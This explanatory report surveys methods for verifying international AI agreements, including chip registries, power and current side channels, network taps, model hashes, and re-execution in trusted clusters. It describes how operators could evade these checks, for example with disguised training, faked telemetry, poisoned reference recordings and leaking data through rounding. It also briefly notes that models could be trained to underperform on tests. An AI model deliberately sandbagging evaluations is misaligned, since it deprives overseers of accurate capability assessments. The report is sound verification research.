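A chip registry lists who owns each AI chip and where it is. Manufacturers would report the chips they make, owners would report purchases and moves, and inspectors would count a random sample. States could use a complete registry to check compliance with a ban on undeclared data centres or a limit on data centre size. Baker and colleagues consider records of ownership less sensitive than records of use, because a competitor can't build anything from them. An enemy could still use the addresses to choose targets.

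Owners could falsify a registry by smuggling chips or by reporting working chips as scrapped. Inspectors can catch this by counting chips, and the chips could also help prove their location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one method, in which servers in known places send messages to a chip and time its signed replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could send the reply from another device nearer the server.

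Outsiders can already reconstruct part of such a registry. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the total. Epoch AI searched public sources for large sites, so an intelligence agency would probably do better.

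Satellite images can show a data centre's cooling equipment, and infrared images can show its heat. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites are hard to tell from ordinary buildings, and an owner could split a large site into several small ones. Any state that has satellites or buys commercial images can repeat the analysis without the monitored state's help, so the images are a good check on a registry. The images can't show whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions.

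### Power readings from the whole site

When thousands of chips train a model together, they usually calculate, exchange their results and wait for the slowest chip before starting the next step. Each step takes about a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with it. Answering customers' questions, called inference, does not produce this steady rhythm.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. They tested it on simulated readings from a meter measuring a whole facility's power. The program detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute observations, or about three a day at each site. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

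The team then tried eight ways of hiding the training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step worked well. In its strongest form, this hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the program still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small training experiments, the method also required between 93 and 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

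The figures are encouraging for a sensor that reveals so little, but nobody has yet confirmed them at a real data centre. The simulations mostly assumed that the equipment between the chips and the meter did not change the rhythm, but a large battery could smooth it out. Other work with a regular cycle would also cause false alarms. A rival who received the readings would learn when the site was training and how long each step took. The rival might use this to guess the model's size, but could not recover the model itself.

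### Current readings from a single chip

A probe on one chip's power cable records much finer detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a coil around the cables of an Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. A program that had learned from some of the models distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy when tested on the others. Training stood out mainly because the current dips when the chip updates the model's weights, since memory speed limits that step.

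The hardest disguise to detect mixed a lot of inference with occasional updates to a small set of added weights. A program that had not encountered this disguise before detected it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the dip in current raised the detection rate to at least 98 per cent. The four disguises tested cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent.

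Because the verifier owns the probe, the operator can't simply type in false readings. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes power use as hard to falsify without physical modifications. However, Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier experiments in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and even its weights, so a file of detailed readings of electrical current could help a spy.

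States could reduce this risk by agreeing on a lower sampling rate, much as Open Skies members limited the resolution of their cameras. The program's accuracy hardly changed when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256. That still left about 39,000 readings a second, and someone would have to test what a spy could learn from those.

### Why a power trace needs a model of the work

Power readings are raw data in the strict sense, since they come straight from a sensor. But an analyst can't convert them into a number of calculations without knowing what the chip was doing. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy for one calculation on Nvidia's A100 chip and found that it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the difference came from the format in which the chip stored its numbers. The analyst therefore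 needs the details of the declared work, just as the recipient of a missile telemetry tape needed the key to it.

An operator can exploit the uncertainty even if everybody knows the format. In the common 16-bit format, a calculation used between 1.1 and 2.19 picojoules, depending largely on the numbers involved. Suppose the operator declares 100 calculations and runs them at the lowest energy, using 110 picojoules. The verifier has to accept anything up to 219, because an honest operator might have used that much. The remaining 109 picojoules would be enough for about 214 hidden calculations at 0.51 picojoules each, the lowest figure the team measured.

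The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Given both limits and uncertainty about the chip's idle power, the team calculated that a power meter could miss at most 1.16 times the work the chip could have done if it had spent the whole period on declared calculations. The figure exceeds one because the hidden calculations could use a simpler format that runs twice as fast. In a test, the team hid 0.41 times the chip's capacity.

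This worst case is harsh, since the cheapest hidden calculations were multiplications by zero, which are useless. More information also narrows the gap:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also the energy that the declared work needs, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Also that the hidden work costs at least as much as real AI calculations the team measured | 0.071 |
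| Also that the chip was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 |

Every row after the first requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues found no ready-to-use method of observing it. A power meter alone is therefore poorly suited to verifying a cap on the total number of calculations. It is more useful for detecting a kind of activity that a site promised not to carry out.

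An alternative is to record the signal that the declared work produces and raise an alarm whenever the signal differs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 with a small model and no examples of forbidden work. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, including disguised training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among inference on the test day, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

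The method depends on a reference recording that is free of hidden training. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The program then missed the best-hidden run completely, and its behaviour on legitimate work gave no sign of the failure. Inspectors would have to watch the operator make the reference recording, much as warhead inspectors have to make sure a reference warhead is genuine.

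Even with identical readings, two national laboratories could disagree. Kimpson took two programs published by Gargiulo and Kulp and ran them on the new recordings. One detected all three runs in which training and inference shared the chip, but it also labelled every recording of the chip processing customers' prompts as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4 per cent of the time but missed the best-hidden run entirely. The results differed because the programs had learned from different examples, so governments would need to exchange those examples as well as the readings.

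### Traffic between chips

Chips that train a model together constantly send one another parts of their results. A device called a network tap can copy this traffic from the cables, and analysts can check whether it fits the declared work. The traffic would help check compliance with more rules than power readings would, because it may contain the numbers from the calculation. For the same reason, someone who collected enough of it might be able to reconstruct a model or read customers' conversations.

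The position of a tap determines what it records. *Collective Communication Profiling of Modern-day Machine Learning Workloads* (2025) describes a test with four servers of eight chips each, in which very little traffic left the servers. A tap on the cables between servers would have missed nearly all the traffic. Taps inside each server would record more, but the verifier would need many more of them and closer access to the hardware.

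Operators can also record the traffic with software. *NIXT* (2026) analyses logs from a tool for Nvidia's communication library. For each exchange, the log records the chip, the type of operation, and the size and speed of the message, but not the message's contents. Engineers can use this to find a slow cable, but a verifier could not use it to tell whether a developer trained on forbidden data. An operator who controls the software could also write a false log.

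Encrypting messages hides their contents but not their timing. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) shows that the timing patterns of encrypted replies vary with the model and the kind of question. Records of encrypted traffic can therefore reveal something about a company's customers.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway would send the verifier only a hash, or short fingerprint, of each piece of traffic, and the operator would have to store the original. The verifier could later pick some hashes and demand that the operator produce the originals for checking in a secure facility.

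The operator needs to know that the gateway sends out only hashes. The design therefore splits the light in the outgoing fibre, so that the operator receives an exact copy of what the verifier receives and can recalculate every hash. Neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied. The gateway would make it risky to send the results of hidden work out of the data centre, but would not reveal the work itself. The team had designed the device but not built it, and expected a demonstration model to take a few engineers several months.

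### Logs from the chips themselves

Every modern Nvidia chip for data centres already reports its power use, temperature, memory use and other measurements. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine of these measurements once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, but only 43 to 87 per cent on the hardest disguised cases. It wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the runs that involved no training. At that rate, a check of 10,000 chips running only inference would produce about 300 false alarms.

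These measurements contain no weights, code or training data, so states could probably share them more easily than traffic. But the operator's computer reads them from the chip, and could replace them with measurements saved when the chip was less busy. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for signs of use that don't rely on the chip's own reports, such as how long a test calculation takes when the chip is also running other work.

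Signatures could make chip logs harder to fake. Baker and colleagues describe certificates, signed by a chip, that would state which code and data it used to produce a result. Developers have already released a limited version. Verification also requires a complete set of certificates, since an operator could otherwise delete any that revealed a violation. The chip's basic software would have to number the certificates or use another method to make missing ones obvious, as the numbered frames do for seismic data.

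A complete set of raw data would reveal what the developer was working on, and when. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to release less. A small security processor would sit beside each AI chip in a sealed case and monitor all data entering or leaving the chip. The processors would combine their records and sign one statement, for example that a model took fewer than a given number of calculations to train. Opening the case would erase the signing key.

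A rival who received this statement could check its signature but not the sum behind it. The statement is a product, or even a verdict if it reports only that the developer stayed below a legal limit. It is also only as reliable as the hardware. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 weaknesses found during 2024 in its own security features and AMD's equivalents. Engineers often can't repair such flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

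### Hashes of saved models

During training, a developer regularly saves the current state of the model. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, but its hash is only 32 bytes long. Changing a single parameter produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the parameters. A developer could therefore give a rival the hash of every saved state without revealing the model.

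The hash commits the developer to one particular file. If inspectors later ask for the model as it was on 3 March, the developer can't substitute a more innocuous-looking version, because its hash wouldn't match. But the hash by itself doesn't show what the file contains, since a developer could publish a valid hash of a 2-terabyte file of random numbers. Inspectors would have to open the file and test it to learn whether the developer's claims about it are true.

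A hash is useless if the developer has deleted the original file. An agreement that relied on hashes would have to specify how long developers must keep the originals and what happens if they fail to produce one. Disks can fail, so a missing file, like a seismic station that stops transmitting, could be the result of an accident or of deliberate concealment. States could require developers to keep copies in two places, so that an accident would be a less plausible explanation if both disappeared.

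Small files need extra protection. Suppose a log entry records only which of 1,000 known programs a chip was running. A rival could hash each of the 1,000 possible entries and see which one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long secret random number to each entry before hashing it, and can reveal the number if inspectors ask to see the entry.

To check the training between two saved states, inspectors need enough stored information to repeat it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for customers who pay a cloud company to adapt a model. It divides the training into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few steps. The company stores the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends hashes of them to the customer. The stored numbers determine everything inside a block, so a secure processor can recalculate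 any block without loading the whole model.

For a model with 14 billion parameters, this made training 11 to 28 per cent slower, depending on the size of the blocks. With the largest blocks, the company had to store 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, which would come to about 87 terabytes for a run with a million examples. Smaller blocks are quicker to check but need more storage, with the most detailed version taking 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples.

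Jin and colleagues note that a matching hash shows only that the stored numbers have not changed since the company committed to them. Checking that the company did the calculation correctly requires repeating it. In their setting, customers want to know whether they received the service they paid for, but a state hiding a forbidden project would have far more money than a company and a stronger motive to defeat the system.

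### Training transcripts and test results

The fullest record of a training run is its transcript, which contains the code, the training data, the settings and the saved states of the model. Inspectors could use it to check almost any rule about how a developer trained a model, such as a cap on compute or a ban on certain biological data. The transcript would also reveal the model itself, so another state's experts could examine it only in a secure facility, where they would need powerful chips to repeat even part of the training.

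A developer could falsify a transcript by leaving out forbidden data or inventing a plausible history for a model that came from somewhere else. Repeating randomly chosen pieces of the run, known as partial re-execution, makes this much harder. But even an accurate transcript covers only the run it describes, so it would not show a second run on other chips. Inspectors would need registries, power readings or signed logs to show that the declared runs account for all the chips' time.

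A test score can be a single number, but it depends heavily on how the tester ran the test. If a model completes a dangerous task in 20 per cent of attempts, it has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Testers could therefore call the same model fairly safe or dangerous depending on whether they allow one attempt or ten. To repeat the analysis, a second state would need the questions, the instructions, the tools the model could use and every answer it gave.

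Those details are sensitive because a model's good answers about making a weapon could help somebody make it, and developers who know the questions in advance can train a model to give harmless answers. Inspectors also need to confirm that the tested model is the one in use, which they could do by comparing hashes. Developers could train models to underperform on tests, which Petrie and colleagues consider a very difficult open problem.

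Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute ran a pilot of confidential testing with Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined, using hardware designed to keep both the model and the test secret. The pilot shows that the equipment can work, but the organisations were cooperating and had little reason to attack it.

### Four zettabytes

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip sends 50 gigabytes of data a second to the others. Together the chips send 500 terabytes a second, or about 3.9 billion terabytes over the 90 days. In less than a ten-thousandth of a second, they would send as much data as the test ban network carries in a day.

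Other records of the same run would be much smaller:

| Record | Assumption | Total for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of saved models | One 32-byte hash an hour | 69 kilobytes |
| Power use of the whole site | 2 readings a second, 2 bytes each | 31 megabytes |
| Measurements built into the chips | 9 a second for each chip, 4 bytes each | 2.8 terabytes |
| Saved models | One 2-terabyte file an hour | 4.3 petabytes |
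| Current readings from every chip | 200,000 a second for each chip, 2 bytes each | 31 petabytes |
| All traffic between chips | 50 gigabytes a second from each chip | 3.9 zettabytes |

A petabyte is 1,000 terabytes. States could exchange the first two records by email and the third on a few disks. They couldn't realistically store all of the last one, so somebody has to choose which part to keep. Even a sample of one byte in a million would fill 3.9 petabytes.

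Random sampling can work well for detecting large violations. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that checking 3,200 randomly chosen records gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1 per cent are false. This chance doesn't depend on the total number of records. But if only one record in 100,000 is false, the same 3,200 checks have about a 3 per cent chance of finding one.

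The result also depends on how inspectors draw the sample. Suppose a data centre makes 10 million transfers, totalling 100 terabytes, and one of them is a stolen 2-terabyte model. If inspectors choose 3,200 transfers at random, they have a 0.03 per cent chance of picking the model. If they choose 3,200 bytes at random and open the transfers those bytes belong to, they are practically certain to find it, because the model makes up 2 per cent of the bytes. But this second method would be bad at finding a short forbidden message.

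Whoever writes the sampling rule makes part of the judgement by deciding which violations are worth looking for. National experts who receive the sample can argue about what it contains, but they can't recover what the rule left out, just as a seismologist can't recover a signal that is missing from a bulletin. States therefore have a strong reason to negotiate the rule openly and to let each side choose some of the samples.

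Rivals can also choose random samples jointly, using a coin-flip protocol that Cankaya and colleagues use for another purpose in their gateway. Each side picks a secret number and sends the other its hash. Both then reveal their numbers, check them against the hashes, and combine them to select the records. Neither can steer the result, because each committed to a number before seeing the other's. A refusal to reveal a number must count as a failure to cooperate under the agreement.

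Compression involves similar decisions. Keeping only the average power use for each minute would erase the one-second rhythm of training, and keeping only message sizes would hide the difference between permitted and forbidden data. States could ask the operator to keep the full record for a few days so that inspectors could request more detail after an alarm, but even one day of traffic would take up 43 million terabytes.

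### Where a training run begins and ends

Many proposed rules apply to training runs above a certain size. From October 2023 to January 2025, for example, the United States required developers to report runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. The sensors can help count operations, but drafters have to decide which operations belong to the run.

Inference only passes information forward through the model. Training also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and an update to the weights. Programs that classify power readings try to detect this difference. But a developer can mix training and inference on the same chip, and an alarm doesn't show that a model learned anything. Kimpson's program reacted the same way to a run that discarded every update.

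Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between training and inference less clear. A model attempts many tasks, another program scores the attempts, and the developer uses the scores to improve the model. Making the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the computing. Suppose a developer uses 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations for the first stage of training, then 0.25 × 10²⁶ for attempts and 0.05 × 10²⁶ for updates. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is over the limit, but it would be 0.95 × 10²⁶, under the limit, without the attempts. Two states that agree on every measurement could therefore disagree about whether the developer broke the rule if only one of them counts the attempts as training.

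The attempts might also run in a data centre the developer has declared as serving customers. The evidence of training would then be in another building, where a few chips turn the scored attempts into updates to the model. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on the first stage of training, but acknowledge that agreements may eventually have to cover the later stages and inference.

Developers can also spread one run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. The rhythm in the power readings would be less useful if each site worked at its own pace and exchanged results only occasionally.

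One suggestion is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Chips in a group of 128, for example, could communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. Suppose each group can send out 100 megabytes a second. If each word or part of a word takes up 200 bytes, the group can send 500,000 of them a second, which is plenty for answering customers. But sending a full set of updates for a trillion-parameter model would take more than five hours, while a normal training step takes about a second.

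Inspectors could check such a limit by looking at the cables, without seeing any code or data. The limit would make large-scale conventional training much slower, but it would not prevent every kind of training. A developer who updated only a thousandth of the parameters could send the changes in 20 seconds, and reinforcement learning requires sending mostly text.

Drafters could limit all computing to avoid having to define training, but this would also restrict ordinary services. A more targeted rule would count every operation that contributed to a model, including the attempts it learned from and the work at other sites. To check compliance, inspectors would have to track the model between sites. Each site could publish a hash of every model state it received or sent, and inspectors could match these records to spot states with no declared origin.

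### What rivals could exchange

The table provisionally divides the records, assuming that the states are serious rivals. Records are disputed if experts have not yet tested their secrecy or reliability well enough, or if their value depends on how much detail they contain.

| Treatment | Data | What another state could check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange openly | Numbers and owners of chips | Totals against sales records and inspections | Smuggled chips are missing |
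| Exchange openly | Satellite and thermal images | Everything, using its own images | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Exchange openly | Power use of a whole site, a few readings a second | Signs of large-scale training | Batteries or other regular work may mislead |
| Exchange openly | Hashes protected with secret random numbers | Whether a file produced later is the original | The developer may lose or withhold the file |
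| Examine only under seal | Saved models, training code and training data | Whether the declared training produced the model | A leak would give away the model |
| Examine only under seal | Contents of traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Inspectors can keep only a tiny sample |
| Examine only under seal | Detailed certificates signed by chips | Which code and data produced a result | They reveal the developer's research |
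| Examine only under seal | Questions and answers from tests of dangerous abilities | Whether the scores are fair | Answers may help to build weapons |
| Disputed | Exact addresses of data centres | Whether the declared chips are there | Enemies could use them as targets |
| Disputed | Detailed current readings from single chips | Type of work, with a trusted reference | Spies may recover parts of a model |
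| Disputed | Measurements built into chips | Type of work, if the readings are genuine | The operator's software can replace them |
| Disputed | Signed totals, such as operations used | The signature, but not the calculation | Flaws in the chips could allow forgery |
| Disputed | Summary test scores | Very little without the full test | Methods differ, and a model may underperform deliberately |

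## Re-running declared AI workloads in a jointly secured computing cluster

The leading proposal for checking saved models, code and training data without handing them to a rival is to examine them in a trusted cluster, a small computing facility that both sides guard. The developer brings in parts of the training record, and the inspecting state repeats the work on its own chips. Only a short answer can leave the building, although a great deal of data can enter it.

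### From a training record to a short answer

While training the model, the developer keeps a full transcript, including any random numbers used, and gives the inspecting state a hash of each saved model. Later, the two states jointly draw random numbers to choose which segments to check. A segment is the training between one saved model and the next.

For each chosen segment of training, the developer delivers the model saved at the start, the data used in the segment, and the code. The cluster checks these files against their hashes, repeats the training, and compares its result with the model saved at the end of the segment. Baker and colleagues describe a version of this method, called partial re-execution, as do Scher and Thiergart.

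| Step | The monitored state provides | The inspecting state provides |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | Transcript and saved models | Rules for the format |
| Commit | Hashes, during training | A dated record of the hashes |
| Choose segments | Half of each random draw | The other half |
| Re-run | Files, and guards for the outer room | Chips, operators and checking software |
| Compare | Evidence of how much honest results vary | The comparison program |
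| Release | A check on everything that leaves | The answer |

The inspecting state owns and operates the chips so that it can trust the result. The monitored state controls the outer room, and its guards block radio signals, watch the operators, and make sure nobody leaves with a storage device. In most warhead schemes, the host supplied the inspection equipment, and inspectors struggled to authenticate it. Files are easier to move than a warhead, so the inspecting state can use equipment it has controlled from the start. It could probably never take that equipment home, because the memory might still hold parts of the model.

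Both sides also have to trust the software that separates the programs inside the cluster. Linux has millions of lines of code, and people have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. Baker and colleagues point to open-source alternatives that can separate programs with only tens of thousands of lines. A security expert they interviewed thought that, after extensive auditing, such software could be suitable even for high-stakes uses.

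### Three hundred random checks

If 1 per cent of the segments are false, a single random check has a 99 per cent chance of not finding one. The chance that 300 random checks find no false segments is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

The cost depends on how often the developer saves the model. Suppose 10,000 chips train a model with a trillion parameters for 90 days, and the trusted cluster has 1,000 chips of the same kind:

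| Interval between saves | Segments in the run | Time to re-run 300 | Storage for the saved weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 2,160 | 125 days | 4.3 petabytes |
| Ten minutes | 12,960 | 21 days | 26 petabytes |
| One minute | 129,600 | 2 days | 259 petabytes |

A saved state complete enough to resume training would be several times larger than the weights alone, so more storage would actually be needed. Inspectors could reduce the work further by re-running only a few of the model's layers, as in Jin and colleagues' system.

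Random checks would probably miss a fake made by joining the records of two training runs, because only the segment at the join would be false. With 129,600 segments, 300 checks would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of including that segment. Inspectors would do better to apply a test that takes little compute to every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

### Accounting for 21.6 million chip-hours

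Inspectors also need compute accounting, which compares the declared work with all the chip time available, to rule out undeclared work on the same chips. Ten thousand chips running for 90 days provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If the developer can't explain 5 per cent of that time, 1.08 million chip-hours are unaccounted for.

The size of a training run that could fit into the missing time is:

operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × chip speed × utilisation

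Suppose each chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly that of an H100 in the common 16-bit format, and achieves 40 per cent of it in practice (its utilisation). The missing time would be enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with 3.1 × 10²⁵ for the whole facility.

Whether a gap of that size matters depends on the compute threshold, Koopmanschap and Barten's term for the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, the gap at one such facility would be well below it, but the combined gaps at seven could exceed it. Inspectors therefore have to add up the gaps at all of a state's sites.

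The gap also becomes more dangerous over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, in less than three years a developer could use 5 per cent of the facility to train a model as capable as one that needs the whole facility today.

Even measuring the gap is difficult. One method that Baker and colleagues propose is to assume that the developer used the chips efficiently and calculate how many chip-hours the declared operations should have taken. If inspectors assumed 40 per cent utilisation but an honest developer managed only 36 per cent, the declared work would account for only 90 per cent of the chip time, and the developer would seem to be hiding the rest. A developer that secretly achieved 40 per cent when inspectors assumed 36 could hide 10 per cent of its chip time.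 To keep the error below 5 per cent, inspectors would have to know the achievable utilisation to within about two percentage points. Published figures range from below 1 per cent to around 90, depending on the hardware and the work.

The other two methods use sensors. One estimates the number of operations, a task for which a power meter alone is poorly suited, and the other checks that the pattern of power use matches the declared work.

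Compute accounting and re-execution also depend on each other. A developer can hide chip time spent elsewhere by exaggerating the declared work. Inspectors would have to look for jobs that appear twice and for calculations that contribute nothing to the result. Baker and colleagues consider the useless calculations harder to find than the duplicate jobs.

### Honest results that don't match

Two honest runs of the same training code can produce slightly different models, because computers round numbers and chips don't always add them in the same order. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the answer back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A training run performs an enormous number of such additions.

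Researchers have made the most progress on inference. Cankaya and colleagues report that many fast inference programs already give bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, software and batch of questions are the same. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that achieves this for one of its leading models, apparently with little loss of speed.

If inspectors have to tolerate small differences instead, a dishonest operator can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token (the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step), about 200 times less than without any check. But a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could still leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the chips are fully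 busy and the operator controls every reply.

Training is harder to repeat exactly. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for auditing outsourced training, describes exact repetition as difficult to deploy on systems tuned for speed. The proposal instead compares gradients, the corrections calculated at each training step, and accepts differences up to a limit based on experiments. Inspectors would have to set that limit for each kind of chip and model, and the monitored state would have an incentive to make it generous.

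Breakdowns complicate the record further. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a run of 21.6 million chip-hours would have about 430 interruptions, and the transcript would have to include an explanation for each restart.

### Records of training that never happened

A successful re-run proves that the declared code and data lead from one saved model to the next. It doesn't prove that the developer trained the model that way, because someone might have created the data or code afterwards to produce the expected result.

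Baker and colleagues collect several defences from earlier research. The two sides can choose the model's starting weights and the order of the data at random, so that the developer can't arrange them to reach a particular result. But the data order can't be fully random in reinforcement learning, because the model produces new training data during training. Inspectors can also test whether each saved model fits the data it was just trained on better than other data, as a genuine one should.

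Inspectors could require the code to follow a standard structure, with one part that calculates the model's error, another that works out the correction, and a third that applies it. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the third part to fewer than 10,000 characters, which would leave little room to hide anything. Inspectors could also replace the part that works out the correction with their own version and see whether the result changed.

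Researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments, and nobody has proved that they rule out every fake. The prototype that Jin and colleagues built in 2026 requires neighbouring blocks to match where they meet, so that many small checks together cover the whole run. However, the customer in their system supplies the training data and settings, so a dishonest company has much less to invent than a developer would have under an AI treaty, where the developer would supply both.

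### Chips that neither side fully trusts

The inspecting state needs chips that behave like the developer's, but it may not trust the companies that make them. If the developer uses American chips, for example, Chinese inspectors might fear a hidden function that reports false matches. They could ask the developer to convert the code for Chinese chips, but those chips might round numbers differently, so the inspectors would have to accept less exact matches. Simulating the developer's chips on trusted hardware would take roughly 10,000 times as much computing as running them.

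States could avoid some of these problems by analysing the data in the developer's own data centre. Many chips offer Confidential Computing, which isolates a program from everything else on the machine and signs a statement of which program ran. An inspecting state could use it to test a model without seeing the weights. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the versions on AI chips could not yet protect work spread over several chips, and rates the method as needing more research. A two-terabyte model wouldn't fit in the memory of even twenty H100s. Small blocks avoid this limit, and Jin and colleagues check theirs on ordinary processors, which have had such protection for longer. However, *OVIG* warns that work inside protected hardware can still be attacked through the chip's internal design or the computer around it.

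Analysis could also take place at the network taps, using the security processors that Petrie and colleagues propose. The processors would have to work fast, because a tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. According to Baker and colleagues, confirming from the tapped traffic that a cluster ran only the declared code is also still an unsolved problem.

In theory, a zero-knowledge proof of each calculation could replace trusted hardware. But Jin and colleagues cite a system that needed up to 15 minutes of extra computation for a single token from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 500-token answer could take more than five days.

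### Chips outside the declaration

None of these checks apply to a data centre that a state has not declared. A secret site with 1 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips would have 202,000 chips. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, they could do about 6.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, about 400 times what could fit into the missing 5 per cent at the declared facility. A government that could acquire those chips secretly would have little reason to risk cheating at the declared facility.

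Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings. Tracking has to begin early because chips already sold are harder to trace. Insiders may also reveal a secret site. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Meta named 529 for Llama 3, not counting many of those who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, so that a whistleblower's meeting wouldn't stand out. They expect whistleblowing to become a weaker safeguard as AI does more of the work and developers need fewer people.

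### Whose program runs inside the seal

A member of the test ban network can download the recordings, run any program it likes on them and reanalyze them ten years later. In a trusted cluster, a foreign government would not receive a copy of the data, so the independence of its analysis would depend on its freedom to choose segments, programs and machines.

The simplest arrangement is one program that everyone agrees on. Each government's experts can read the code beforehand and test it at home on their own models. But any mistake they overlook will affect the only answer anyone receives. A developer who knows every detail of the test can also prepare for it, so Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some of the tests and keeping others secret.

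Each state could instead run its own program on the same sealed data. The test ban treaty offers a precedent, since members can have the centre in Vienna run their software. If two programs each miss 10 per cent of fakes and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent of fakes will get past both. But the second program may catch almost no additional fakes if both are based on the same published method.

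The monitored state would have to approve each program, perhaps without reading the secret test questions inside it. It could insist that the cluster let the program query the model but not read individual weights, and that the answer be very short. The states would also need a rule for what to do when the programs give different answers, such as running a third program or releasing a little more information about the disputed segment.

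Duplicate clusters in different countries protect against a rigged machine or a dishonest operator. If their chips came from different suppliers, a hidden function in one cluster would probably make its results differ from the others', unless the suppliers had colluded. But each additional cluster is another place the model could leak from, and the developer's government would be unlikely to agree to put one in its rival's capital. Scher and Thiergart mention a neutral country as a possible location.

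Separate programs in one cluster therefore look like the best compromise for the newest models. States could keep a second cluster for older models, whose theft would do less harm.

Even with separate programs, national experts would lose the freedom to investigate anything odd. A seismologist who notices a strange signal can examine it in many ways the same afternoon, but an analyst outside the sealed cluster would have to write another program and get it approved. Inspectors could work inside the cluster if they accepted severe restrictions. Scher and Thiergart suggest that under a different method that also gives inspectors access to code, inspectors might have to live on site with limited contact with home. If AI were advancing quickly, the secrets they learned could be out of date within months or a couple of years.

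States could keep the files sealed instead of deleting them, so that the files could be examined again later. Baker and colleagues suggest that this might deter cheating, since a fake that passes today's tests could fail better ones in future. Long storage would be harder to justify for customers' conversations, which they suggest keeping for perhaps only a few days.

### How short answers add up

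A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, come to 16 trillion bits, so nobody could steal them through such answers. But some valuable secrets are much smaller. Ten yes-or-no answers can identify one number between 1 and 1,024, which might be an important training setting that a rival had spent months looking for.

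A state that supplies its own program could hide such a question in it. The state could present the program as a check on a segment but write it to output "match" only if the setting was above 512. It could then change the threshold in later runs to narrow the range. Warhead inspectors could have done the same if they had been free to change the AVNG's thresholds.

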